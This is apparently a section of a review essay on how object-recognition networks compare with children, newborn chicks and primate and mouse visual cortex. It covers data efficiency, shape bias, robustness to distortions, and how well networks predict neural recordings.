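A network and a person can score equally well on distorted pictures but have learned to do so in very different ways. Many of the best-scoring networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures, which may have included close matches for most of the test pictures. A person may instead rely on a preference for overall shape that takes little practice to acquire. Their scores would differ only when the test pictures changed in a way that the network's training set did not cover.

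One way to tell these possibilities apart is to give the brain and the network experience that is as similar as possible. Researchers have estimated how many images a child has seen, trained networks on video from cameras worn by children, raised chicks in rooms simple enough to simulate, and degraded a network's training images to match an infant's vision. None of these methods removes the difference in what evolution supplied before birth, and the main dispute is about how large that difference is.

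### Wiring from the genome

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and colts can walk within hours. Deer mice dig burrows typical of their own species even when foster mothers of another species rear them. Children learn a great deal, but not mainly from labelled examples. Zador cites a system for answering questions about pictures that was trained on more than 10 million examples. A child asking one question a second for 12 hours a day would need nearly eight months to collect as many.

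The genome is too small to list each of the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, and Hasson and colleagues put the number of synapses at over 100 trillion, so there is at most one bit for every 17,000 synapses. The genome therefore has to hold compact rules for wiring a brain, a compression Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". He thinks it also works as regularisation. A short set of rules is too short to include the accidental details of one animal's surroundings, so it tends to keep what was useful over many generations.

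Animals still need to learn some things. An animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows near its own home. Innate abilities and learning also work together. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, which suggests some innate circuitry for faces, but they must learn which faces belong to their family.

If Zador is right, evolution shaped much of a child's vision, and counting only the images the child has seen leaves that out. But the genome is too small to specify most individual synapses. Their settings have to come from experience or chance, so a child inherits something more like a good architecture and learning rule than a trained network.

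In a related argument about machines, Sinz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that more data alone will not make them robust and that they need better inductive biases. In the three-bit example, two short rules fitted all six known answers. Similarly, more pictures of the same kind might never settle which of two learners is right about a new one.

Defenders of direct fit reply that natural input is much richer than it looks. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes this as a central assumption of the view that Hasson and colleagues defend. An infant who picks up a cup sees it from many angles, at many distances and in changing light, with each view leading smoothly into the next, whereas a photograph from the web shows only one view. An infant's experience therefore contains few objects or labels but many linked views. Hasson and colleagues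 also accept that the genome plays a role in regularisation, so both sides agree that evolution contributes but disagree about how much.

### How robust children are

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, derive opposite predictions from the two positions. If robustness comes from long exposure to the world, young children should be much less robust than adults. If it comes from a suitable inductive bias, it should appear early.

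They tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 with a version of the procedure that Geirhos and colleagues had used with adults. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds instead of 200, and the children could take as long as they needed to point to an answer. To keep the children interested, they turned the test into a game in which a character such as a spy or a detective was in training. They used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. Some children saw the photographs with salt-and-pepper noise on up to 35% of the pixels, and others saw them with smeared and warped outlines.

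Accuracy rose with age, most between the 4 to 6 and 7 to 9 age groups. But the youngest children also did worse on undistorted pictures, mainly in certain categories. They recognised 36% of the clocks, while adults recognised 97%, but they did almost as well as adults on aeroplanes. Relative to each group's score on undistorted pictures, the youngest children lost about as much accuracy to noise as adults did, and only slightly more to the warping.

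*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* compares children's visual experience with a network's by counting fixations, the moments when the eyes stay almost still and take in most of their information. Children aged 4 to 6 make about 2.56 fixations a second and adults about 3.42. Multiplying these rates by waking time gives the highest estimate of how many images a person has seen. Because a child may look at the same room for an hour, the paper also gives lower estimates that assume one new image every second, every eight seconds or every minute.

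By the highest estimate, teenagers aged 13 to 15 have seen 779 million images. The network SWAG scored about as well as they did on the more heavily distorted pictures, 64.2% against 65.9%, but it processed 7.2 billion images during training, about nine times as many. By the two highest estimates, two ImageNet networks had processed about as many images as the youngest children, but they were 15 to 30% less robust. However, BiT-M, which trained on 14 million different pictures, was about as robust as children who had seen a similar number of images under one of the moderate estimates, if repeated showings of the same picture don't count.

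These results are good evidence that people do not need decades of visual experience to become robust, but they are less informative about the first few years. A five-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has made roughly 200 million fixations at the rate above, so robustness could still come from experience before the age of four. The measure relative to undistorted accuracy also makes weak performers look more robust than they are, as effective robustness can. The paper acknowledges this and uses absolute accuracy for its comparison with networks.

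*Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, however, cites findings that children do not recognise familiar objects in clutter, noise or unusual lighting as well as adults do until they are at least 10. This is compatible with the results from Bern, where absolute accuracy also kept rising after age six. Young children seem to develop an adult-like tolerance for some distortions before they know as much about objects as adults do.

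The children's strategy also changed little with age. When a picture's shape and texture conflicted, every age group mostly went by shape. Their shape bias, the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture, was between about 0.88 and 0.97. No network in the comparison had a shape bias close to that, including the one trained on 3.6 billion pictures.

### Video from children's head cameras

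A more direct test is to train a network on what a child saw. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained networks on video from individual children and found that the networks learned features useful for recognising everyday objects. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) repeated the test with newer methods and many more comparisons.

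The videos come from SAYCam, for which three children, known as S, A and Y, wore head cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of about 6 and 31 months. The networks learned from single frames without labels. In the most successful method, a network learned to give similar codes to differently cropped, blurred or recoloured copies of the same frame. Orhan and Lake then froze the network and, for most of the nine tests, trained only a simple readout on top of it. They expressed each score as a percentage of what the same type of network scored when trained on ImageNet.

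| Training data | Amount | Average relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Child S | 194 hours | 69.7% |
| Child A | 141 hours | 66.5% |
| Child Y | 137 hours | 64.5% |
| All three children | 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Adults' head cameras | 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Short YouTube clips | 200 hours | 74.5% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | about 128,000 pictures | 69.7% |
| No training | none | 18.6% |

These percentages are not accuracies. They mostly reflect ordinary recognition, since only one of the nine tests used distorted pictures. The averages also have standard errors of about 6 to 8 points, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, a few weeks' worth of a child's waking experience is clearly enough for a general-purpose network to learn a good deal about objects. Having the camera on a child does not seem to matter much, since video from adults did about as well.

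The networks trained on children's video gave more weight to the background than the ImageNet network did, and were less robust when familiar objects appeared against new backgrounds. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same tendency. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may need to see objects against many different backgrounds before it learns to ignore them. A child who spends most of the day at home sees few backgrounds, yet can still identify a cup in someone else's kitchen. Either children learn to do this from some other part of their experience, or they start with a bias towards treating objects as separate things.

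The comparison is not quite fair to either the networks or the children. The SAYCam videos total only about 40 days of waking life and do not record touch, and the networks did not use the sound. Children also choose what to look at, whereas a network is trained on whatever frames it is given. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes a study in which 144 babies looked longer at new scenes than at familiar ones. But the cropped, blurred and recoloured copies gave the networks variety that the child never saw, and the brain probably cannot use the same learning algorithm. Orhan and Lake estimate that a realistic amount of experience would be about a hundred times as much video, and note that other researchers were already developing a better camera to record it.

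### Extrapolating to a whole childhood

*How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan, 2021) didn't have enough video to train a network that matches people, so it trained networks on increasing amounts and extrapolated the trend. It estimated that a network would typically need between a million and a billion years of natural visual experience to match people on ImageNet, and even more to match them on tests of robustness.

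Two years later, the estimate had fallen to a few years. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, trained 78 vision transformers, this time varying the size of the network and the resolution of the pictures as well as the amount of video. The full set had 4,971 hours, of which 74% came from adults' head cameras, about 13% from feature films and only about 10% from SAYCam. The networks learned by filling in hidden parts of single frames. Orhan then fitted a formula to their accuracy:

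$$\text{accuracy} = f(V)\,g(P)\,h(R)$$

Here V is the amount of video, P the number of parameters and R the number of pixels. Each factor is linear in the logarithm of its quantity, such as $f(V) = a + b\log V$, so there are six numbers to fit. Because the three factors multiply, more video helps more when the network is larger and the resolution is higher. The 2021 estimate did not include this effect because it held network size and resolution fixed. With the smallest network and the lowest resolution, the new data again give an estimate of 1 million to 100 million years.

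After this training, each network needed some labelled pictures to learn the category names. Orhan tried a smaller and a larger set.

| | Hours of video | Parameters | Pixels per side | Accuracy, fewer labels | Accuracy, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, actual | 4,971 | 633 million | 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| ImageNet, projected | 20,000 | 2.5 billion | 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |
| Distorted pictures, actual | 4,971 | 633 million | 476 | 28.0% | 39.0% |
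| Distorted pictures, projected | 124,000 | 15.8 billion | 2,380 | 45.0% | 70.6% |

On ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses. Orhan takes 90% as the lower limit of human performance on this test. The distorted pictures are the 17 sets from Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 experiments, on which people average 72.3%. Orhan concludes that networks can reach human-level accuracy and robustness from human-like experience without strong inductive biases.

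The projection for ordinary pictures is plausible, because it requires only four times as much of all three quantities. But the formula has no upper limit. If each doubling keeps adding about 10 points, one more would take the projection past 100%. The gains must shrink at some stage, and these data don't show where. Two other formulas gave broadly similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

The projection for distorted pictures is much less certain. It goes 25 times beyond the data, and it comes close to human accuracy only with labels for about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in addition to 321 practice pictures. With the practice pictures alone, which is what people in the experiment received, the projected accuracy is 45%. Orhan allows the extra labels because people already knew the categories, which is fair, but the result then depends on how much prior labelling one assumes they had.

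The paper's conversion of hours into years also understates the requirement. Orhan equates 20,000 hours with 2.3 years and 124,000 hours with 14.2 years, which assumes video running day and night. For a person awake 16 hours a day, the figures are about 3.4 and 21 years. A five-year-old has been awake for about 22,000 hours, which is more than the 20,000 projected for ImageNet but less than a fifth of the 124,000 projected for distorted pictures. The comparison is loose, because 72.3% is an adult score and young children would score lower. Even so, the results from the children in Bern suggest that people become robust with less visual experience than these networks would need.

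The fall from a million years to a few is the most useful result for Hasson and colleagues' forecast. It suggests that a large amount of natural video is not enough for a small network, and that network size and rich data have to grow together.

### Chicks in a world with one object

Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which they can't do with a child. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes an experiment by Justin Wood in which 35 chicks hatched in darkness and each spent its first week alone in a chamber with two screens. The only object a chick saw that week was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees on one of the screens. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, so in the second week Wood showed that object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other. A chick passed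 a trial if it spent more time near the familiar object.

The chicks recognised their object from 11 viewpoint ranges they had never seen. They did so even when the new view differed more from the familiar one, pixel by pixel, than the unfamiliar object did.

Pandey, Lee, Wood and Wood rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video-game engine. They moved a virtual agent through them and recorded 10,000 images from its point of view for each of the four rearing conditions. Convolutional networks learned from these images without labels. A simple classifier then used the frozen networks to tell the two objects apart from new viewpoints, a task on which guessing would score 50%. With five learning methods, the networks averaged between 68.5% and 82.6%. A network in which each block of layers learned from its own error, which is more plausible for a brain than ordinary training, also reached the chicks'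 level.

The classifier had an advantage over the chicks because it received labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges before it was tested on the remaining one, so most new views had labelled neighbours on either side. When the researchers gave it labelled images from only one range, which is closer to what the chicks faced, its accuracy fell but stayed well above chance.

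The experiment also separated the effect of architecture from that of learning. Training with SimCLR, a contrastive method, raised the accuracy of a 10-layer network from 60.1% to 88.9%. A 34-layer network scored 76.1% before training, and the same training added only 4.2 points. The larger network scored this high without training because convolutional layers build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. This supports Zador's point that good wiring can replace some learning. The smaller network still ended up more accurate, which shows that learning can also make up for weaker wiring.

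A test of sampling density supports direct fit more specifically. The researchers varied only the number of images sampled from the same chamber. The SimCLR network improved with more images up to about 20,000, then levelled off. An autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct each image, did not improve. Dense sampling therefore helped only with a suitable objective, as expected from Hasson and colleagues' conditions for direct fit.

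In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) extended the comparison to vision transformers, which have less built-in spatial structure and are reputed to need enormous amounts of data. They trained two kinds that learn from the order of events over time and concluded that these are no more data hungry than chicks, meaning that the transformers could learn from the same visual environment. They did not match the number of images, because researchers have no agreed way to count images for an animal.

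By some estimates, a brain may make a learning step every 100 milliseconds. At that rate, a chick awake for 12 hours a day would make about 3 million steps in its first week. A chick that has seen only one object has therefore had a lot of data if we count learning steps, but almost none if we count objects. The experiments show that such an environment contains enough information for a general-purpose network to learn to recognise an object, but they do not show that the network learns as much from each glance as a chick does.

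Timing may matter more to chicks than to the first set of networks, which learned from still images in no particular order. Chicks that see their object move too fast or in jumps fail to recognise it properly later. According to *Parallel development*, networks that used time as a teaching signal also succeeded and failed on many of the same viewpoints as the chicks. That comes closer to the standard of equal errors than matching the chicks' average score would. But telling two objects apart in an empty room is a small part of human robustness.

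### Training pictures that sharpen with age

Newborns see a blurred, washed-out world, and their vision improves gradually. Some researchers think this poor start is useful because the brain has to rely on overall shape before it can see fine texture. Children born with cataracts offer some support for this idea. After surgery, they start with sharper vision than a newborn's, and some have lasting trouble noticing changes in the arrangement of a face's features. But they also missed a period of normal vision, which could cause the same trouble.

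*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by changing only the pictures a network received during training. The researchers collected measurements of sharpness, colour vision and contrast sensitivity from birth to the age of 25 and used them to schedule how the pictures changed. Early in training, the pictures were blurred and nearly grey, and lacked faint detail. They became clearer as the simulated age increased, usually by one, two or four months for each pass through the training set.

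The contrast step did most of the work. A program splits a picture into wave patterns of different widths and deletes those whose strength is below a threshold. The threshold is proportional to

$$P_{\max}\,(1 - C_t)$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest pattern and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at age t, on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls faster still as the network gets older. Strong, wide patterns carry the outline of large objects and survive from the beginning, while weak ones mostly carry texture and appear later. With the contrast schedule alone, shape bias was 0.73. With blur alone it was 0.41, and with all three changes it was 0.85.

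An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million pictures had a shape bias of 0.34 and named 63.0% of ordinary test pictures correctly. One version of the schedule raised these figures to 0.70 and 65.0%. Another reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the version that most favoured shape reached 0.90, within the human range. Lu and colleagues found similar increases with eight other architectures.

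The researchers chose these versions by comparing different settings on the same shape test, so the near-human scores partly reflect that choice. A separate test is more convincing. It uses pictures of scenes whose parts, such as buildings or trees, together form a hidden shape. The most shape-based network identified 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model that has since had several successors.

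The training also improved robustness. At the strongest settings, a network trained on the middle version of the schedule was about twice as accurate as an ordinary one on pictures with noise, blur, rain or snow. The gain on blur is unsurprising because blur was part of the training. But the network also did better on noise and bad weather, which it had not trained on, whereas in Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 experiment, training on eight distortions gave almost no protection against a ninth. Accuracy against one standard adversarial attack rose from 11% to 39%, although a stronger set of attacks might lower that figure.

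When Lu and colleagues shuffled the order of the same degradations, the network developed a weaker shape bias. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the order and not just from the variety of pictures. They describe this comparison only for shape bias, so it doesn't show how much of the gain in robustness depends on order.

This result makes it harder to choose between wiring and data as explanations. Evolution gives infants poor eyesight, but in these experiments poor eyesight has its effect by changing the training data. A genome could give a child a useful inductive bias by controlling when the eyes mature, without specifying any of the connections the child will use to recognise a cup.

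Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) found similar effects with a different method in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. They moved the training images from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and also trained networks to give similar codes to neighbouring video frames. They used no labels for this training and did not copy Lu and colleagues' schedule, so the study tests the same idea but is not a replication. In one experiment, they trained on about 35,000 frames from child S, with the infant-like stage taking up the first 30% of training, and then measured errors on distorted ImageNet photographs.

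| Learning method and network | Infant order | Shuffled order | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 71.5 | 80.2 | 77.0 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| DINO, transformer | 70.3 | 77.5 | 70.2 |
| DINO, ResNet | 66.7 | 89.6 | 77.4 |

The infant order beat the shuffled order every time, and it clearly beat standard training in three of the four cases. In a smaller experiment with videos of single objects, going from grey to colour worked best, shuffling came second and going from colour to grey was worst. These results are better evidence than Lu and colleagues' that order affects robustness as well as shape bias. The comparison with standard training does not isolate the effect of order, because the standard networks also lacked the objective based on neighbouring frames.

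However, shape bias increased much less. The highest value was 45%, on a somewhat different measure and with only three object categories. One network trained in the infant order recognised fewer silhouettes than its standard counterpart (41% against 54%). Lu and colleagues' near-human shape bias therefore still needs an independent replication, preferably one that uses their contrast schedule, which was the most important component and which Cai and colleagues left out.

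Cai and colleagues also suggest that depth perception develops through experience, because a network trained in the infant order correctly judged which of two markers was closer in three simulated views of a drop. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Even if a network reliably learned depth from video, that would show only that experience can be enough to develop depth perception, not that infants begin without any sense of depth.

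## Recordings from the visual cortex

A network may match a person or a chick at recognising objects but still process the pictures differently. To compare the processing, researchers record brain activity while an animal or a person looks at pictures, and then run the same pictures through a network. Most of the recordings from monkeys come from the ventral stream, a chain of areas that primates use to recognise objects. Signals pass from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to complex things such as faces or hands.

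A network's units do not correspond one to one with neurons, so researchers predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of many units. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, use a common method that picks the weights W giving

$$\min_W\; \|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

Here X contains the activity of the network's units, with one row per picture, and Y the recorded responses. The second term penalises large weights, which keeps the model from fitting noise. The researchers then predict the responses to pictures they left out of the fit and correlate these predictions with the recordings. A neuron's response varies even between repeats of the same picture, so many studies divide the correlation by the highest value possible given this noise. If a perfect model could reach only 0.8, a model that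 reaches 0.4 scores 0.5.

The score bears on robustness only indirectly, because it measures how well a weighted sum of units reproduces the neurons' responses, usually to undistorted pictures, rather than how accurate the network stays under a shift. A network might contain features that match the neurons well alongside fragile ones with no counterpart in the brain. The fit would give the fragile features little weight, but the network's own classifier might depend on them. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which uses human brain scans, adds that a good score can hide mismatches, because it does not show which dimensions of the brain's response the model recovers.

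### How sensitive neurons are to small changes

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured the robustness of neurons directly. The team recorded from 21 sites in the IT cortex of one monkey and fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to predict the responses. For each picture and site, they used this network to compute the small change to the picture that should move the predicted response the most. The monkey then saw the original and changed pictures for 100 milliseconds each, and the team retrained the network on the new responses. They repeated this over six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the smallest changes became 2.7 times as effective on the monkey's neurons.

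The sensitivity of site i to changes of size ε is

$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon}\big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\big|\right]$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the site's response to picture x and $σ_i$ is how much its response varies across ordinary pictures. A sensitivity of 1 means that a change of size ε can move the response by one such standard deviation. The size is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives a size of √3, or 1.73.

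Every site responded to changes that people could hardly see. When the change was of size 1, fifty online participants could tell whether two pictures were identical only 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A change averaging about 4 in size was enough to make a picture from the category a site responded to least produce as strong a response as one from the category it responded to most. At size 10, such changed pictures drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the categories they responded to most, although most of the changed pictures did not look as if they belonged to those categories. For comparison, Guo and colleagues put the perturbations that Elsayed and colleagues used on hurried viewers at 48.7 on this scale.

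Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The attacks on the networks used full knowledge of their weights, while the attacks on the neurons relied on an imperfect stand-in for them, so a better attack on the neurons could only make them look more sensitive.

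The monkey's brain as a whole may still be more robust than these networks. Each change targeted one site, and recognition presumably draws on a very large number of neurons, so a change that strongly affects one of them may leave their combined signal almost the same. Guo and colleagues suggest that the rest of IT, or an area that receives its output, may correct such errors. They also allow that primate recognition may be less robust than people assume. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the monkey did not have to recognise anything.

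Results from adversarially trained networks are a reason to prefer the first explanation, at least for people. These networks have units as stable as the recorded neurons, yet Bartoldson and colleagues found that they still misclassify many perturbed pictures that people name correctly. If only the stability of single units mattered, we would expect people to fail on those pictures too. However, nobody has run an attack on human recognition that improves from day to day as this one did, and the evidence from neurons comes from 21 sites in a single animal.

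### Predicting neurons after a shift

A network might match neurons only on the kind of pictures used for the fit. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, tested this with over 300,000 recorded image presentations. Seven monkeys saw 8,233 different pictures over 109 sessions. The researchers took features from eight networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, and fitted a weighted sum of these features to each neuron's responses.

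For the ordinary test, they held out a random quarter of the pictures. For the shifted tests, they sorted the pictures by hue, saturation, intensity, colour temperature or contrast, and held out the top quarter, the bottom quarter or a band in the middle. The score was the squared correlation, corrected for noise. When they held out the top quarter, the networks kept between 20% and 66% of their ordinary score:

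| Network | Pictures held out | Share of ordinary score kept |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Highest colour temperature | 66% (best case) |
| ResNet-18 | Highest hue | 33% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | Highest saturation | 20% (worst case) |

High intensity and high contrast therefore also lowered every network's score by at least a third. Squaring makes the losses look larger, since keeping 20% of the squared correlation means keeping about 45% of the correlation. *Evaluating how brains generalize*, Harvard SEAS's news story about the study, gives the 20% as if it were the general result. It also quotes Madan as saying that such a model "breaks down completely", a description that does not fit the best case.

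Some of the drop may also be unrelated to the shift. The random quarter and the shifted quarter contain different pictures, and responses to highly saturated pictures might be harder for any model to predict. A set of similar pictures may also produce less varied responses, which lowers the correlation even if the prediction errors stay the same size. The researchers could check this by adding some of the highly saturated pictures to the fit and testing on the rest.

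The middle band is awkward for a simple version of direct fit. When the held-out pictures had medium contrast, the fit included pictures with both lower and higher contrast, so on that property the test pictures were inside the interpolation zone. Scores still fell. Distance in the network's own features was a better guide. For each test picture, Madan and colleagues found the most similar picture in the fit and measured

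$$D(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where u and v are the two pictures' features in a ResNet-18. The average of these distances had a rank correlation of -0.45 with the score across all the shifts. This agrees with Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that closeness to training examples predicts success better than lying in their convex hull does, although a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation unexplained.

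The shift in this experiment was between the pictures used to fit the weighted sum and those used to test it. The networks may have been familiar with all the pictures, as Madan and colleagues acknowledge, and CLIP had probably seen plenty of highly saturated photographs in training. The failure therefore suggests that the match between networks and neurons depends partly on which pictures are used to fit the weights. It does not show that the networks recognise objects badly in the test pictures. If a network's features were the neurons' features in another arrangement, weights fitted on some pictures should work for the others, given enough data.

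### A model trained on many mice

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, got much better results with a different method. They trained a network directly on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. The network's main part, the core, learned from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice and more than 900 minutes of video. They then froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts, such as the weights for individual neurons, to data from four new mice.

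All the training used natural videos. The tests also included still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and clouds of drifting dots. With 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, the model predicted responses to the striped patches with a median correlation above 0.55, after correction for noise. A network of the same design that learned everything from one mouse needed more than an hour of video to do as well. The shared core helped with all the other kinds of stimulus too.

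Because the design was the same in both cases, the gain came from the data, which fits Hasson and colleagues' forecast. It is less clear why this model handled a shift when those of Madan and colleagues mostly didn't. The studies involved different animals, brain areas and kinds of shift. Mouse neurons may be easier to model, and striped patches are in some ways simpler than the videos the network learned from. The most important difference may be that Wang and colleagues let the network learn its features from neurons, whereas Madan and colleagues kept features learned for other purposes and adjusted only the weighted sum.

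Extra model capacity may be a disadvantage when there are too few recordings. *Probing Multimodal Fusion in the Brain* (2025) compares how well a linear model and a more complex one predict brain scans of people watching films. It concludes that complex models can do better on material like the training films but are more likely to overfit, so they may generalise less well to unfamiliar films.

### Whether scale makes networks more brain-like

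If larger networks with richer data were approaching the brain's way of seeing, they should also predict neurons better. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks to test this. They varied the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of pictures, from one per category to the whole of ImageNet or of EcoSet, a collection chosen to reflect the objects people commonly meet. They then compared the networks with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and with the pattern of mistakes that primates make on 240 pictures. A score of 1 is the highest possible. Their fitted curves are

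$$S_{behaviour} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{neural} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

where C is the amount of computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The behavioural score keeps rising towards 1, while the neural score levels off at 0.48, less than half of the maximum. The rise towards 1 is extremely slow, however. Halving the remaining behavioural gap takes about 100,000 times as much computing, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

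Adding training images improved the match to the neurons more than adding parameters did. For the best match, the researchers estimate that a tenfold increase in computing should go into about five times as many training samples and twice as many parameters. The type of image also mattered. Networks trained only on photographs of places fell below the curve, and training on handwritten digits had almost no effect. Convolutional networks matched the neurons fairly well before any training, but other architectures caught up with enough data. Using a training objective that needs no labels did not remove the plateau.

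The rising behavioural score doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that 700 times as many training pictures made a ResNet-50's errors hardly more like people's. Gokce and Schrimpf compare which objects an observer tends to confuse, whereas the earlier finding used error consistency on distorted pictures.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared how well hundreds of existing networks predict IT neurons. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks predicted the neurons better, and the best explained about half of the variation. Beyond that, the match got worse instead of leveling off. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on a version of ImageNet, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

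They think accurate networks now rely on features that people do not use, such as backgrounds and watermarks. To test this, they had people mark the parts of each picture that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best, and more accurate networks matched them much less closely.

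The plateau is better established than the decline. Linsley and colleagues compared already trained networks that differ in many ways at once, and their trend lines follow only the best-matching network at each level of accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own networks under controlled conditions and found no general decline, though few of their networks were as accurate as the latest ones. Both studies use the same IT recordings, made with 168 electrodes, so they are not fully independent, but Linsley and colleagues also found the decline in a second set of IT recordings.

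### Evidence against a plateau

Human brain scans give a somewhat different picture. Raugel and colleagues trained versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, and used them to predict the brain activity of people looking at photographs. Four sizes trained on the same 1.7 billion pictures gave these average correlations:

| Parameters | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
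| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Each increase in size improved the match, mostly in higher areas, and the differences were statistically significant. But increasing the number of parameters about 50-fold raised the correlation by only 0.011, and the last increase added less than either of the earlier ones. These figures would also fit a curve that is close to levelling off. The average correlations are low partly because they cover much of the brain and are not corrected for noise. The best-predicted spot reached 0.45.

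In the same study, training raised the largest model's average correlation from about 0.03 to 0.09. The correlation reached half its final value after about 2% of the training. The match with frontal areas took much longer to develop than the match with early visual areas. Networks trained on ordinary photographs also became more brain-like than those trained on the same number of satellite or microscope pictures. A short training run, or one on a narrow set of images, could therefore miss improvements in the areas where scale seems to help most.

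The test itself can also cause scores to plateau. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compares many vision models with human brain scans and finds that the best models predict a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain does. Once models reach that level, the score can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. The same models showed no ceiling of this kind on a measure based on which pictures produce similar activity. This explanation fits the brain scans better than the monkey recordings, where the score stopped rising at 0.48 on a scale already adjusted for the highest possible value.

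The training method may matter more than size in the early visual areas. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) finds that adversarial training makes a network predict V1 and V2 considerably better than ordinary training. The adversarially trained network was an AlexNet, a design from 2012, and it ranks third of 450 models on one public test of V2. Guo and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was also the best starting point for modelling IT. Robustness to small perturbations thus seems somewhat related to similarity to neurons, although Hoak and colleagues found it only weakly related to similarity to human vision in general.

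### Training networks on neural data

If robust networks resemble the brain more, making a network resemble the brain might make it more robust. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of how neuroscience could make AI systems safer, lists fine-tuning on brain data as a promising approach, but says that researchers still need to understand when robustness can pass from neural data to a network.

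Guo and colleagues' results suggest a limit to what such training can achieve. If single neurons in IT are no more stable than the units of an adversarially trained network, then copying individual neurons' responses should not protect a network more than adversarial training does. A larger gain would require copying whatever makes the whole system robust, such as the way other areas combine the responses of many neurons. Recordings from a few hundred sites may not contain that information.

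Training on neural data could also improve robustness simply by making a network rely more on low spatial frequencies, the broad patterns of light and dark in a picture. Random noise and many adversarial perturbations mainly alter fine detail, so such a network would resist them whether or not it had learned anything else about the brain. Lu and colleagues improved robustness without any recordings, by removing faint detail from pictures early in training. A fair test would compare a network trained on neural data with one that relies equally on coarse patterns but was trained without the recordings. Another control would pair the recordings with the wrong pictures, which keeps the overall statistics of the responses but removes their information about each picture.

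Other methods borrow from the brain without fitting recordings. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that vision and hearing networks become less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations when their units' responses vary randomly, as real neurons' do. The variation makes the responses to a clean input and its perturbed version overlap, but too much variation lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to base their decisions on the parts of a picture that people had marked as important. These networks predicted the responses of IT neurons significantly better, and their sensitivity to adversarial attacks became more like people's. Such marks are much easier to collect than recordings, but they reflect what people think they use, which may differ from what their visual system uses.

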